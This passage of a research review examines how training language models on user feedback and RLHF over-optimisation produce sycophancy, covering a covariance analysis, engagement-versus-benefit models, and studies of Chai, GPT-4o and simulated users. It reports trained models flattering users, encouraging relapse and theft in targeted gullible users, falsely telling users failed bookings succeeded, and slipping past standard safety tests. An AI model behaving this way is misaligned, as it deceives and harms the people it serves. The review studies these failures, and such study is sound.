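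On the best-of-n curve, going from d = 5 to d = 6 lowers the gold score from 2.5 to 2.4 while the proxy keeps rising, which is enough to meet the 2022 definition. Such a dip doesn't matter under the 2024 definition, which is met if full optimisation of the proxy leaves the gold score below zero, the starting policy's score.

### The covariance rule

A short calculation predicts which way a given feature of the outputs will move, which neither definition does. In the ideal case, the exact solution to RLHF with a KL penalty is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the output's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the optimisation pressure, which is high when the KL penalty is weak.

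Let g be any feature of an output, such as its length or whether it flatters the user. The average of g under the trained policy is N/Z, where

- N = the sum of p₀ × g × exp(βr) over all outputs
- Z = the sum of p₀ × exp(βr) over all outputs

and p₀ is an output's starting probability. Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of r in both sums. So N′/Z is the current average of g × r, and Z′/Z is the current average of r. The quotient rule then gives

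rate of change of the average of g = average(g × r) − average(g) × average(r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of g and r under the current policy. As the pressure rises, training increases whatever correlates positively with reward among the policy's current outputs, whether or not the reward depends directly on g.

For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between outputs with and without the feature, where p is the feature's current share. One example is the assistant whose candid and flattering styles grew in proportion to their agreement rates of 50% and 60%. Multiplying each style's share by its agreement rate at each update is equivalent to setting r to the logarithm of that rate and raising β by 1. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, so the rule predicts that flattery's share initially grows by 0.25 × 0.18, or about 4.6 percentage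 points per update. This is close to the actual first increase, from 50% to 54.5%. Growth slows later because p(1 − p) shrinks.

The rule also covers the true goal. If g is real worth V and the reward is again V + X, average worth changes at the rate Var(V) + Cov(V, X). If the errors are independent of worth, the second term is zero and average worth can't fall. It falls only when the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance, which means that, among the outputs the policy now produces, the worse ones tend to get higher rewards because of the errors. An over-optimisation curve peaks where the two terms cancel. This fits Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation of the 2022 results. The rule doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors, because they make Z infinite.

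### Sycophancy as a covariance

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this reasoning to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. The feature is whether the answer endorses that belief. Under light optimisation pressure, RLHF increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user earn more reward on average than answers that correct them. If the starting model almost always corrects the user anyway, p(1 − p) is close to zero and sycophancy changes little.

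Under heavier pressure, the average reward is no longer enough to predict which answers training will favour, because exp(βr) gives enormous weight to rare high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.05. At β = 1, the average of exp(βr) is 2.72 for agreement and 2.47 for correction, so training still increases agreement. At β = 2, the averages are 7.4 and 221, so training favours correction. Heavier pressure can also favour flattery if a few flattering answers score very high.

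The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of answers. If the standard formula for human choices fits, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if it wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten match-ups but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% overall. Its average log-odds are still about −0.09, so the reward model gives correction the higher average reward.

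Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the mistaken belief. They have not tested this. It matters for personal assistants because, in a personal-data loop, the user nearly always judges answers to her own messages and claims about her own life.

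The main experiment used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers generated for each prompt. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, which is less often than a general story about RLHF and flattery would suggest.

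The gap predicted the direction of change. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on prompts where correction scored higher. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it was before that training. However, the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging style. The reward models were also small compared with those that companies probably use.

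The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. If agreement has the higher average of exp(βr) for a prompt, λ is the logarithm of the ratio of the higher average to the lower, divided by β. Otherwise, λ is zero. In the example above with β = 1, λ is log(2.72/2.47), or about 0.09. Among policies that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model did, this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result.

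The minimal penalty keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model may learn to fool during training, and a way to know which beliefs are false. An answer key can show this for quiz questions, but not for a user's belief that her sister ruins her sleep.

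### What changes in a loop

Nearly all of these results assume that the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. In a personal-data loop, the developer relearns the reward from users who have been reading the assistant's messages. The covariance rule still describes each round, but several rounds together are no longer equivalent to optimising one fixed reward for longer.

In the earlier example, the flattering style went from 50% to 86% of mornings in ten updates. If flattery makes the user more receptive to it, so that her agreement rises by one point per update, from 60% to 69%, the style's share reaches 93% instead. If she tires of flattery and her agreement falls by one point per update, the share reaches only 74%. The calculation can't determine which will happen, because that depends on how people respond to the assistant over time.

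Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements normally helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the gold score. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 7.4, the single-round score is zero, and four rounds would raise it to about 5. But the estimate assumes constant coefficients, and the gold model that supplies the judgements in the study never changes. If the assistant has already taught the user to like its style, her fresh judgements contain some of the error they are supposed to correct. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call the general problem co-adaptation, where the policy and its evaluator come to share blind spots.

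The starting point can also move. If the developer measures KL divergence from last month's model, ten rounds of distance 1 may take the policy about 10 from the original, though no single check shows more than 1. This uses the 2022 study's assumption that distances roughly add up. On the illustrative best-of-n curve, the whole gain in the real goal is gone at a distance of 10.

Maier and colleagues leave such feedback effects out of their main argument because the research is too preliminary. They claim that nobody can predict the point where Goodhart's law takes over. That seems too strong for a fixed reward model, since the 2022 study's formula predicted gold scores well beyond the data used to fit it. But a developer who has only taps and return visits can't fit such a formula, because that requires a gold model to measure against.

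## Do engagement and approval track what is good for the user?

Engagement and approval both carry some information about whether the user benefits. A user who gets nothing out of the morning insight will probably stop opening it. Coming back is also stronger evidence of benefit than tapping "agree", because it takes time she could spend on something else, and by then she knows what she got from her last few visits.

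In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI argues that it wants what its users want. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, so a short visit is often a good sign. It also tracks how regularly people return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", and says that people ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it is working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

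The passage on return visits was still on OpenAI's site in June 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* attributes to the post some sentences that aren't in the June version, so either OpenAI edited the post or the article misquoted it.

OpenAI's defence holds only if whether users come back is a better signal of what is good for them than how long they stay. There is a theoretical argument for this, but it supports a weaker conclusion than OpenAI's.

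### Impulsive and reflective preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective, and treats the reflective ones as what the person really wants. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips in front of him. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl.

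In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. While her reflective side is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average. After each item, her reflective side wants another with probability q. The time an item takes would be worth 1 to her if she spent it on something else. Her impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability p the item hooks it, and she moves on to the next one whether or not her reflective side has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

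Her session therefore has two phases. In the first she still wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each one gains her v − 1. In the second she has had enough but impulse keeps her going. It lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs her 1. Adding the phases together gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)
- expected benefit = (v−1)/(1−q) − p/(1−p)

The impulsive phase makes a session longer but reduces its benefit to the user. Her reflective side decides whether to start a session, so she doesn't visit if the expected benefit is negative.

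Suppose v = 2 and q = 0.8, and the developer makes the content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Average session length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | she stops visiting | 0 |

A developer who logs only session length will see it double and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero benefit.

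Better content can produce the same log. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the content holds her considered interest for longer, sessions also go from 5 items to 10, but her benefit rises from 5 to 10. So a ten-item session can give her a benefit of 10 or 0, and the developer can't tell which from its length.

Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. Benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 to about 6.2 items, then falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 14.5 items. Benefit rises and falls as it does in the over-optimisation curves, but here the cause is a conflict within the user, whose behaviour the developer has measured perfectly.

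More use can mean less benefit even for a user with no impulsive side (p = 0). If the developer replaces a short run of good items (v = 2, q = 0.8) with a long run of mediocre ones (v = 1.2, q = 0.9), sessions double from 5 items to 10 and benefit drops from 5 to 2. An assistant that spreads one finding over a week of messages could have this effect.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose developer wants only to make users better off but mistakenly treats what users do as evidence of what they want. So even if OpenAI's goals are aligned with its users', as it claims, its metrics could still be poor.

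The model does support OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. Starting a session is a reflective choice, so a visit shows that the user expects to gain something, or at least not to lose. Return visits are therefore evidence that an assistant is "useful enough to come back to", but a poor measure of how much users benefit. In the table, the user is willing to visit when the benefit is 5, 4 or 2, and is indifferent when it is 0. Real users differ in what else they could do with their time, and those with better alternatives would leave sooner, so a falling return rate would give some warning. But a change that removed most of the benefit for most users could still leave the return rate nearly unchanged.

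For a personal assistant, it is doubtful that users always visit deliberately or can accurately estimate what the product is worth to them, as the model assumes. A notification at breakfast can make a visit more like impulsively eating the next potato chip. A user who believes a flattering but false insight can't accurately judge the product's worth, and she may come back for more such insights after what feels like careful reflection.

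### The audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether what people engage with on Twitter (now X) differs from what they prefer on reflection. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

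In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and, as a baseline, the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The baseline matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The users read the two sets shuffled together and, for each tweet, said what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

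The engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side both rose by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.75. The tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

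When asked what they wanted, users slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement ranking overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall and a misleading one for political tweets, where the ranking had amplified anger the most.

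The researchers expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that keep users coming back, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness (0.12), but also more anger (0.27), sadness and anxiety. If Twitter tested this ranking for retention, the testing didn't remove the content that made people angry.

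Ranking by what people say they want may be only a partial remedy. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A personal assistant that learned from its "agree" button instead of from which messages the user opened might similarly send fewer upsetting messages, but also fewer that contradict the user.

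That simulation was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covers a single point in time. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no detectable effect on polarisation over periods of up to three months. The audit is therefore good evidence of what the algorithm selected and whether people wanted it, but much weaker evidence that the selection did them lasting harm.

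### Sycophantic advice

Wanting something on reflection is still different from benefiting from it, and in personal matters the difference can be large. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots side with the person asking. Across 11 models, the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

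Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those posted on the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community that it was wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

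| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author (801 people) | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The figures are for people who got the sycophantic reply compared with those who got the other one. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply.

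Participants nevertheless approved of the sycophantic replies. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that in both the tone experiment and the live chat, people rated these replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted the model more, by 6% to 9% depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. In the live chat, the quality rating rose by about half a point, while willingness to repair the relationship fell by about the same amount. Training on those ratings would favour the chatbot that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

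Participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the other one. This problem is harder than the one in the potato-chip model, where the guest knows he has overeaten and would say so if asked. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion will report that the advice was good, and a longer or more thoughtful survey won't necessarily change their answer.

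The experiments have limits that make the size of the preference uncertain. In the live chat, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The chat therefore shows that people preferred flattery to condemnation, which is a weaker finding than a preference for flattery over a balanced answer. Nobody established who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who came away feeling justified may have been right. The 13% refers to a stated intention to return after one session, and it is unknown whether participants would have returned or apologised.

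### How users rated disempowering conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two other institutions have studied ratings from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to hand over actions that ought to express her values, such as writing a message to a partner.

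Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development. An assistant that comments on someone's sleep, moods and family would work mostly in the riskier areas. Conversations most commonly distorted beliefs through sycophantic validation, in which the assistant confirmed what the user already suspected, often about what another person was thinking. Outright fabrication was less common.

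Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average.

Where the researchers found signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were still above average if users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Part of this difference comes from the method. The main evidence for the second kind of harm was that users expressed regret, as when someone sent a message the assistant had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me", and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The difference may also arise because users can mark down a harm only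 if they notice it, and most of those who adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

These ratings can't show that users preferred the disempowering answer, because users saw no alternative in the same conversation. Users who rate conversations are also self-selected. Someone who asks for a finished text to send and gets it has good reason to be pleased, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer. Potential for disempowerment also doesn't always lead to harm, since a doctor has the same kind of influence over a patient and usually uses it well.

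The researchers also tested whether a preference model (or reward model) favored disempowering answers as users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. The preference model was therefore less biased toward disempowering answers than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect users from them.

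### Do people simply reward flattery?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether people reward flattery. The chatbot studies could be read as showing that they do, and that training on their reactions must therefore produce it. The Meta study used three public datasets in which people had compared answers from language models. In Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, paid workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each chose among four answers.

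Earlier work often counted any agreement as a bad sign. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade separately whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test cases, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers 92% of the time. The researchers then asked how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

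| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result everywhere. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as for valid factual claims, where they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Someone who prefers an answer that confirms a true statement is rewarding accuracy, but an audit that ignored whether claims were valid would have counted this as a preference for flattery.

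In Community Alignment, one of the three datasets, people tended to prefer the less agreeable answer when users made unsupported claims about themselves (a gap of −7.7 points) or invalid claims about moral and personal matters (−2.3). If people simply rewarded flattery, they should have preferred the more agreeable answer in these cases too. The preference for agreement evidently depends a great deal on how the organisers collected the judgements and from whom.

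On those same invalid moral and personal claims, though, the gap was +3.4 points in HH-RLHF and +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, the largest the paper reports for any combination of validity and topic. Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like a personal assistant's log, because real users judged answers to their own messages. This fits, but doesn't prove, the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better written, and the three datasets differ in many other ways. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

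The audit and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. Even when Cheng and colleagues gave people either clear affirmation or clear disapproval, rated quality differed by only 9%. The pairs in the preference datasets were often equally agreeable, so raters had little chance to reward flattery. In the experiments, a small preference for agreement also coexisted with large effects on what people believed about themselves.

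The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people modestly reward agreement on average, often for good reasons, and that some groups of raters mark it down when it is unwarranted. The evidence for a strong taste for unwarranted agreement comes mainly from people judging answers about their own conduct and relationships. The morning assistant would ask its user to make the same kind of judgment. Even the well-founded preference for agreement is risky in training, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. If most of the claims in the data are true, a model can learn that agreeing with the user earns reward without learning that the claim has to be true.

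## What have assistants learned when trained on user feedback?

In one simulation, models trained on users' ratings learned to encourage drug use and theft when talking to users who rewarded such encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. The evidence from real products is less extreme and harder to interpret. Chai, a company that runs companion chatbots, got longer conversations and more return visits, but didn't examine what its chatbots said to get them. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that its model had learned two ways to avoid penalties, neither of which involved flattery.

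### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it further on the reactions of simulated users. Each round went as follows:

1. The model replies to simulated users, whose backgrounds and opening messages another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in advance.
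2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the new model goes into the next round.

The last step uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples. Direct preference optimisation needs two answers to the same request, which a thumbs button doesn't supply. The team trained until the average rating stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version because a company would probably choose it.

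The conversations covered four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and want support for giving in.
- In booking-assistance, users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always returns an error, which they can't see.
- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
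- In political-questions, users ask about a public issue in a way that reveals their own views.

The starting model behaved acceptably in most conversations, though it sometimes gave bad advice and already tended to agree with users' politics. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved much worse. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praised her plan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

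When a booking failed in booking-assistance, the model told users that it had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether they should book, for example because of the weather in New York. In action-advice, it left out the risks, and many more users went ahead with the action. In political-questions, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

KTO explores only through random variation in the model's own replies, so these behaviours must have grown from small differences between fairly ordinary answers. The covariance rule would predict this if slightly more encouraging answers got slightly higher ratings. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and in early experiments with a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations. The result doesn't depend on one model or one algorithm, although all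 these models are small and date from 2024.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

Because not everyone in therapy-talk would realistically reward encouragement to relapse, Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their stored profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

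An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting wins, but only by a tenth of a point, so a developer who watched the average would hardly notice the difference.

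The choice of training examples can magnify that small gain. The paper's pseudocode uses the top-rated 6.25% of conversations as positive examples, so if 2% of users give enthusiastic ratings, their conversations could make up nearly a third of those examples. Real feedback buttons might have a similar effect if delighted users press them more often than merely satisfied ones.

The model could learn to identify gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, half the users were gameable and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned from the original profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made its replies more cautious. When both groups had identical openings, the model could only tell them apart during the conversation, and it gave harmful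 replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. A personal assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and sleep records would have far more clues than these models did.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every training round. Even when this data made up 75% of the examples, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. The safety data probably contained few gameable users, so a model could learn to behave well on those examples and still encourage users who rewarded it for doing so.

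A second approach used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The team tried four versions: one with a general instruction, one with a list of principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

Filtering with a judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed many harmful replies, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. With filtering, the model stopped claiming that bookings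 had succeeded and instead talked users out of making them. Users may never notice this, whereas they will eventually discover a false booking.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the change. One test adds the user's opinion to a quiz question and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Another adds a statement that the user likes, dislikes or wrote a poem, argument or maths solution, and checks whether the model's feedback becomes more positive. The third measures how toxic the model's sentence completions are. The trained models often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved models' scores on the tests but didn't fix their behaviour in therapy-talk.

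The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations not used in training. A model trained only on action-advice, for example, also told users that failed bookings had gone through. The standard tests probably missed the problem because their prompts don't resemble a conversation with a user who would reward bad advice.

Williams and colleagues also had a therapy-talk model reason in writing before it replied, which it had not done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it included a patient's continued use of the service as a reason to support his drug use. This is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate him, because the researchers repeatedly pressed it for its deepest motive in the prompt, and such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

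### How realistic is the simulation?

The simulation is good evidence that this kind of training can teach an assistant to find and exploit users who reward harmful advice, but it assumes that such users exist. Evidence on what people prefer partly supports that assumption. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, and Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. However, rating an agreeable answer a little higher is much less extreme than rewarding encouragement to steal medication.

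Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools sometimes work and trying something dangerous doesn't reliably lead to a good experience. They wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They didn't test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical, but they cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' judgements could teach models to mislead the evaluators about facts and code.

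Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. The team also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, expecting more manipulation, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short conversations had. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about an assistant that learns from the same person for months.

### Longer conversations at Chai

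Chai's app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to keep them talking. The team took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The chatbot normally drafted four replies. A smaller reward model scored each one by predicting how users would react, and the app sent the reply with the highest score.

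The chatbot's weights stayed the same, so only the reward model learned from users. Choosing the best of four replies also applies fairly light optimisation pressure. On the scale used for the over-optimisation curves, it moves the policy a distance of about 0.8 for each reply, compared with about 3.2 for choosing the best of 60,000.

The team drew its training data from 50 million partial conversations. It labeled replies by what users did next, so no one had to rate them. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. In another, it counted as good unless the user pressed a button to regenerate it.

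The team then ran A/B tests comparing users who had the reward model with users who didn't. In tests that usually lasted about twelve hours, a reward model that predicted whether the user would reply lengthened conversations by 51%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the assistant's response without regenerating it lengthened them by 21%.

A longer test followed separate groups of new users for thirty days. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

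| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, but the longest conversations clearly didn't bring the most people back. Selecting replies that users wouldn't reject hardly lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as selecting replies that kept people typing. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that session length and the decision to return can reflect different preferences.

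Low ratings seem to have been more useful than high ones. About 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four, so a four-star rating carried little information. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length. Models trained to avoid one-star replies, or both one- and two-star replies, lengthened conversations by about 9% and 10%, respectively.

Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal, on the assumption that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it for longer. They did not measure whether users felt better, slept less, grew lonelier or wished they had stopped earlier, so their experiment can't detect a gap between engagement and benefit. They also didn't study what the preferred replies had in common, so the paper doesn't show whether the reward model favoured better stories, declarations of affection or cliffhangers.

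Williams and colleagues suggest that engagement training could have contributed to a man's suicide after he talked to a Chai chatbot. They note that the chatbot's published messages resemble those their own models learned to write. The resemblance makes the link worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the reward model selected those messages or that another system would have replied differently.

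Some of Chai's numbers also deserve caution. The paper's abstract gives a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain among the experiments in the paper appears to be 54%, and that came partly from switching to a better chatbot. Several results in the text still have "X" where a number should be. The thirty-day comparison is clearer and supports the main finding that using users' reactions to select replies increased retention.

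### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says that, besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

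In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second explanation three days later, it added that the changes to feedback, memory and fresh data had each looked beneficial separately. Its early assessment was that the thumbs signal had probably amplified the sycophancy once the main reward signal weakened. OpenAI also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

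The thumbs signal is a plausible cause because people sometimes reward unwarranted agreement. But it was also useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

None of OpenAI's usual checks specifically measured sycophancy before release. The offline tests and the A/B test looked good, and the expert testers who had doubts were mostly concerned about the model's tone and style.

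Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that gives a more detailed account of the decision to launch. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, used intelligence and safety tests to choose a handful, and tried those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it each day.

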